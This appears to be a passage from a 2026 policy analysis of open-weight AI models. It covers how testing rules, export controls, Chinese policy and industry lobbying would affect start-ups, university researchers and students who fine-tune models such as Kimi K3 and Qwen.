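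### Where start-ups, researchers and students appear

The letter's signatories mention start-ups and universities mainly as beneficiaries that can adapt models built by others. CyberScoop summarised the letter as claiming that such organisations benefit most, though the signatories also list established businesses. CyberScoop contrasted this claim with security experts' warnings that low-level criminals, who lacked the skill for serious attacks, would be among the main beneficiaries of widely available AI tools.

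Amodei welcomes industry proposals to test the most capable models while exempting weaker ones, "such as those from startups and academia". This wording treats small developers' models as weak, which is fair for most base models that small teams train themselves, but not for strong models that they fine-tune.

Sacks and other critics see smaller developers as competitors that regulation could shut out. Researchers have a separate interest in keeping access to models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

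The Brown students used a student model as proof that control was futile in the case of GPT-2, and EleutherAI did the same with GPT-3. Neither the letter nor Amodei's reply makes this argument. It was much weaker by 2026, when no student group could have trained anything like K3. People who thought restrictions would fail pointed to Chinese companies instead.

Neither text discusses what a test would cost a small team, though the shared evaluation tools the signatories request would help with that cost. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has the longer list of signatories, which includes hundreds of companies and investors but no university or current student project. EleutherAI and LMSYS, which began with volunteers and students, did sign it. Student teams rarely last long enough to hire a lobbyist, so their interests in this dispute were represented mostly by companies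 that want to sell them services or hire them.

### Whether mandatory testing would reach small teams

A capability trigger would make testing compulsory for any model that can do certain things, regardless of who built it or how much compute they used. It would avoid the main weakness of the state and EU compute thresholds, which is that they can miss a dangerous model trained with little compute. Its effect on small teams would depend on whether the capability level that triggers testing changed as models improved.

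The White House's term "state-of-the-art" describes a level that rises as models improve. Few small teams' own base models would reach it. But a model would no longer be covered once better ones appeared, even though it was as dangerous as before.

A fixed level would catch small teams eventually, because the cost of matching any given model falls. Suppose it falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, as it did for GPT-2. A model that costs $500 million today would then come within Arcee's $20 million budget after

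log(500 / 20) / log(2.5) ≈ 3.5 years.

The rate could be quite different for larger models. If the danger is real, though, the start-up's model would need testing as much as the original did.

Fine-tuning would bring small teams under the rule much sooner. Anyone who fine-tunes Kimi K3 gets a model about as capable as K3, so a trigger that applied to every model would cover the new one at once. Compressed to four bits per weight, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of at least 18 H100s. Renting 32 of them, to leave room for training, would cost about $1,500 a day at $2 per GPU-hour. A university group could afford that, though the engineering would be hard, since QLoRA tested its method only on models with up to 65 billion weights.

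Testing every such derivative would quickly overwhelm the testers. People added about 200 derivatives of Qwen models a day in 2026. If models above the trigger had 1% as many, two would arrive each day, and testers taking 30 days for each review would be reviewing about 60 at any time. Most would differ from the original only in tone, language or file format.

A better rule would test the original model once, after experts had tried to make it as dangerous as possible through further training. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. The test would cover most of what a student group could do to the model, so lawmakers could exempt derivatives that used little additional computing. They would still need a safety margin, because a little fine-tuning in a dangerous skill, similar to what the s1 group did in mathematics, could raise a model from just below the threshold to above it.

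This solution works less well for foreign models such as Moonshot's K3. If Moonshot does not submit K3 for testing and American law applies only within the United States, the first developer that regulators can reach may be a university group that has fine-tuned it. The students would then have to pay to test abilities that Moonshot had built into the model, while the untested original remained available to everyone. Lawmakers could avoid this by having a public body test important foreign models, as the American and British institutes did with K3. Requiring tests of fine-tuned models would also miss those made for crime, because their makers would not submit them.

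### What export controls can still do

Export controls work well on a model that stays on its developer's machines. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

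The government could not do the same to K3 after 27 July, when anyone could save a copy. Khawam argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at chokepoints, places where people still need something a government can withhold.

Axios lists several measures that officials had considered for Chinese models. The table adds two that Anthropic supports and gives the likely effect of each.

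| Measure | What it could stop | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales to China | Training of larger Chinese models | Every model already public |
| Action against industrial-scale distillation | Collection of new answers from closed models | Data already collected, and open teacher models |
| Putting a developer on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist | Use of its models by American companies without a licence | Use abroad, and use by people who ignore the law |
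| Making hosts liable for security breaches | Cheap commercial access to very large models | Private use, especially of small models |
| An official warning | Use by cautious buyers | Use by everyone else |

Liability for hosts would most affect very large models like K3, which few people can run themselves. Putting Alibaba on the Entity List could hurt small teams badly, since most new derivatives start from Qwen. American students and companies would probably obey, but a fraudster would keep using a saved copy.

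Limits on chips avoid that unfairness because they apply before anyone trains a model. They would still affect students indirectly. If Chinese companies trained weaker models, or could not afford to give them away, small teams would have less to build on.

In an August letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), senators argued that the administration's unpredictable actions gave customers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. Because nobody can switch off such a model, it could appeal to a company that had lost access to Claude overnight after the June order.

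### Whether China may restrict its own releases

The Chinese government could prevent these releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, asks why it has not. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness", which some observers took as a commitment to open weights. Webster points out that Xi also asked for security and controllability, and for better measures against loss of control. He concludes that Beijing wants both openness and security and has not decided how to balance them.

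So far the benefits are clear. Open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world, attracted investment and talent to start-ups, and challenged the high prices of American companies. Webster considers what might outweigh this:

- *Political dissent.* He thinks this is unlikely to cause a ban. People in China go through several identity checks to get online, so the authorities could probably trace an attempt to organise with an AI model.
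- *Cyberattacks on China.* This could change officials' minds. But an attacker also needs skill and computing, and Chinese systems were already vulnerable to well-equipped states such as the United States.
- *Biological or chemical weapons.* A convincing demonstration might alarm the leadership. It could respond by requiring developers to filter training data or add safeguards instead of ending open releases.
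- *An accident abroad.* Chinese models trail American ones by some months, so officials may expect the Americans to meet new dangers first and give them time to react.

The last of these is risky because it assumes that the Americans would notice a danger and disclose it quickly. It also resembles the NTIA's advice to treat closed models as an early warning, so both governments would be relying on the same few months' notice.

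Companies may also close their models for business reasons. Alibaba kept its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model behind an API. Webster attributes this mainly to Alibaba's cloud business, since the company has the machines to serve customers itself. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its largest models but asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue. Students who use Qwen therefore depend on Alibaba's commercial plans as well as on decisions in Washington and Beijing.

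### Congress and the software industry's appeal

By September some members of Congress preferred promoting American open models to restricting open weights. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation that would encourage the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Another proposal, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would put oversight of advanced AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argued that people could see and question a civilian agency's decisions, but not the unpublished White House framework.

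The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, published *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* in August 2026. It wants the government to publish guidance on checking where an open model came from, keep federal purchasing neutral between open and closed models, and fund shared tools for testing and defence. The paper also names students and researchers among those who learn to build AI with open models.

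Its main principle is to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release". The law would judge how an organisation uses a model, regardless of how it obtained the model. Small teams would gain a lot from this, because a student who published a derivative model would not be responsible for fraud a stranger committed with it.

The principle works for ordinary crimes, where police can find an offender and a court can order compensation. It is much weaker for a deliberate pandemic, since punishing the attacker would not undo the harm and the attacker might not care about being punished. The Alliance acknowledges that malicious people can misuse open models, but it does not say whether any model would be too dangerous to publish.

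On 2 December the Alliance again urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, emphasising lower costs and benefits across many industries (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). Those benefits are a good reason not to ban all open models, but they don't help a regulator decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release.
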